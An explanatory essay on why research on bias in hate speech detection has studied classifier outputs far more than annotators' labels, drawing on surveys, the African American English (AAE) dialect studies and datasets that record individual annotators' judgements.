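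The survey gives no exact count of papers on annotation, and it covers every kind of social bias. At least 54 of the papers studied word vectors, which programs learn from raw, unlabelled text, so these papers usually had no annotators to examine. Another 17 papers covered hate speech detection, and 17 covered language modelling or dialogue generation. So in 2020, researchers studied bias in hate speech classifiers about as often as bias in generated text, and rarely studied the labels in either case. The team found papers by searching for "bias" and "fairness" and following citations, so they may have missed some that discussed annotators in terms of expertise or reliability.

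*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) covers only race. Out of roughly 6,200 papers in the field's main archive, it found 79 that engaged with the subject, including 21 on abusive language and eight on text generation. In each of these two groups, five papers aimed mainly to detect bias. The survey treats labels as a separate stage at which bias can enter and gives three examples: a scheme for analysing grammar that did not fit AAE, the priming experiment, and Waseem's comparison of activists with crowdworkers. It also gives three examples for model outputs, but both lists are only illustrations, so their equal length is little evidence that the two stages received equal attention.

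A more recent review, *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), describes biased output in hate speech detection but not its suspected cause, the labels in the training data. The review covers about 200 papers published up to August 2024. Its section on the sources of bias inside a model has headings for training data, data collection, the ambiguity of language, and the splitting and encoding of words, but none for annotators. Its introduction cites Sap and colleagues for the finding that large language models used in hate speech detection can flag AAE disproportionately, and presents this as a bias that emerges when models are applied. But Sap and colleagues had trained much smaller networks on labelled tweets, and argued that the problem began with the labels.

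Nobody seems to have counted how many hate speech studies examine each stage. The surveys support the claim that, up to 2020, bias research in general paid far more attention to predictions than to labelling, though they don't show that nobody studied annotators. On dialect, Sap and colleagues seem to have been the first to test whether annotators misjudge AAE.

The later complaints are also true only in a narrow sense. Davani and colleagues were right that the effect of annotators' stereotypes on classifiers was unknown, and that effect is still largely unmeasured. Research on language models as annotators was new when Das and colleagues wrote, but by 2026 several teams had published tests with personas. Törnberg's claim holds mainly for the effect of names and dialect in the text being labelled.

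### Labels as the correct answers

Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they chose to study model outputs rather than labelling, so any explanation is an inference.

One reason labelling received less attention is that researchers used labels as the correct answers when they tested classifiers. A classifier that copies annotators' mistakes then appears to make none, as in the worked example of biased labels. This practice is hard to avoid, and even Sap and colleagues, who doubted the labels, calculated their classifiers' false positive rates against them.

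If this explanation is right, researchers should have found label bias only when they brought in another source of information, and that is largely what happened. Sap and colleagues used a dialect estimator and new annotators, and Waseem used activists as annotators. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) likewise says that annotation bias easily goes unnoticed unless researchers look for it.

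In most projects, researchers collected several labels per text and could see that annotators disagreed, which was a warning sign. But a researcher who assumes that each text has one correct label will tend to treat disagreement as careless work. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that in a dataset of sentiment labels from 1,481 people, about a third of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority. In another dataset, the same was true of 27 of the 82 annotators when they labelled disgust. Some of these people may have been careless, but dismissing a third of the annotators as noise could hide real differences in judgment.

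### Datasets without their annotators

Researchers who wanted to study annotators often lacked the data. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which dataset creators release labels. The last column of the table shows the most a researcher could learn about dialect bias at each level, if the dataset contains enough AAE.

| What the dataset contains | Examples | What it could show |
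|---|---|---|
| One final label per text | Founta, 2018; Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Whether labels correlate with dialect |
| How the votes were split | Davidson, 2017 | Whether AAE texts divide annotators more |
| Each person's labels, without names | The Gab posts that Davani and colleagues used | Whether a few annotators cause the pattern |
| Each person's labels and background | A sentiment dataset from 2018 | Whether groups of annotators differ |

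The two datasets that Sap and colleagues mainly used are at the first two levels, so to learn anything about annotators they had to recruit new ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues could compare annotators by race only for sentiment, because their hate speech dataset did not record annotators' race.

A lack of suitable datasets is the explanation with the most direct support. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research that models annotators' differing judgements, this shortage has held the work back. Wang and colleagues found that 48 of their 135 hate speech datasets use simple majority labels. But missing data cannot be the full explanation. Al Kuwatly and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that a 2017 paper had introduced, yet in 2020 they still described the effect of annotators' demographics as "sparsely investigated".

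### The cost of asking people

Studying annotators requires recruiting people. Sap and colleagues needed more than 20,000 ratings for the priming experiment and obtained approval from their university's ethics board. Davani and colleagues had to exclude three in ten of the people they recruited. Experts such as activists cost more than crowdworkers and are harder to find in large numbers. Reading hate speech can also distress annotators, which *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* gives as a reason to automate more of the work.

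Testing outputs is much cheaper than studying labelling. Once Sap and colleagues had trained their classifiers, they could run them on millions of tweets without paying anyone to read the tweets. Field and colleagues found that research on race relied heavily on a few kinds of ready-made test material. Nine papers used the 2016 tweets sorted by dialect or the estimator used to sort them, 11 used lists of names, and ten used identity words, often in template sentences. None of this material records people's self-reported race. Few researchers used an existing dataset of tweets by people who had stated their race, which suggests that convenience influenced what researchers tested.

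Cost is a weaker explanation for why datasets include so little information about their annotators. Founta and colleagues had already paid for about half a million labels, at five per tweet, and a short questionnaire for the workers would have added little to the cost. Al Kuwatly and colleagues studied annotators without recruiting anyone, whereas some studies of generated text do need new participants, including those that train and check a regard classifier. Cost probably explains the small size of annotation studies better than their rarity.

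### The move to general language models

Researchers have also shifted their interest from single-task classifiers to general language models. Anyone with access to a chatbot can collect its answers and compare them. The labels used to train it are harder to get because developers often keep annotators' ratings and instructions private, although there seems to be no count of how often.

The shift came too late to explain the first complaints. In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues counted no more papers on language modelling and dialogue than on hate speech detection. The shift fits later complaints better, including Törnberg's remark that most studies examine generated text or single tasks. The review by Guo and colleagues may show the same effect, since they searched for papers that combined "language model" with words such as "bias" and "fairness", and that search could easily miss a paper on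 how crowdworkers label tweets.

At the same time, researchers have new reasons to study annotators because of language models. Companies need people to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and those people disagree too. Two of the most detailed sets of individual labels, DICES-350 and DICES-990 (2023), cover these disagreements.

### Datasets that keep individual labels

The DICES datasets contain relatively few texts but many judgements of each. According to Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, they have more than ten times as many annotators per text as two common datasets on toxicity and hate speech, so researchers can compare how groups of annotators judge a single text. However, most of the texts do not split annotators into opposing groups, and the texts are a chatbot's answers, which are a poor substitute for tweets in African American English (AAE).

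Giorgi and colleagues looked for differences between groups of annotators in Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset in which 8,472 annotators labelled 39,565 social media posts from 2019. The dataset records eight attributes of each annotator, including race. A typical annotator labelled about 16 posts, and a post received about 3.5 labels on average. The number of labels per post varies widely, with a standard deviation of 27, so at least one post must have received more than 200. Researchers can compare groups reliably on the most heavily labelled posts, but on most of the others a group may be represented by one person or by nobody.

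Sparse data like this shrinks a lot when researchers set minimum standards for inclusion. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) kept only 6,227 posts from Measuring Hate Speech, about a sixth of the original number, after removing annotators with fewer than 20 labels and posts with fewer than two annotators. The average annotator in that dataset contributed fewer than 20 labels. A 2021 toxicity dataset that also records annotators' race has more than 100,000 comments, but only 4,638 met a slightly stricter standard.

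Datasets that include each annotator's individual labels are no longer unusual. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) brings together 46 such datasets in English, the oldest from 2007, which its authors believe is the largest collection of its kind. But the collection also covers humour, emotion and politeness, and the labels often come without information about the annotators. MD-Agreement, for instance, contains offensiveness labels for 9,814 tweets about the Black Lives Matter movement, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, according to *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025). Researchers can use it to study how annotators disagree, but they need more information about the annotators to relate that disagreement to their backgrounds.

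No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to report what share of hate speech datasets include each annotator's individual labels. In the neighbouring field of argument quality research, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that 24 of 103 datasets include them. Fewer than half of the hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed report any demographic information about annotators. Even when a paper states, for example, that 60% of its annotators were women, it may not release data showing which labels those women assigned.

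Some new datasets describe their annotators in much more detail. *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers toxic language in six languages, lists each annotator's age, nationality, politics, religion and sexual orientation, and whether they have been a target of toxic language. It has only three annotators per language, too few to show how any group labels. Colleagues could probably recognise some of them from such detailed descriptions. Prabhakaran and colleagues ask dataset creators to publish annotators' backgrounds only when they can do so responsibly.

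For research on dialect, it would be more useful to record whether an annotator understands African American English (AAE), and this information is also less sensitive than religion or sexual orientation.
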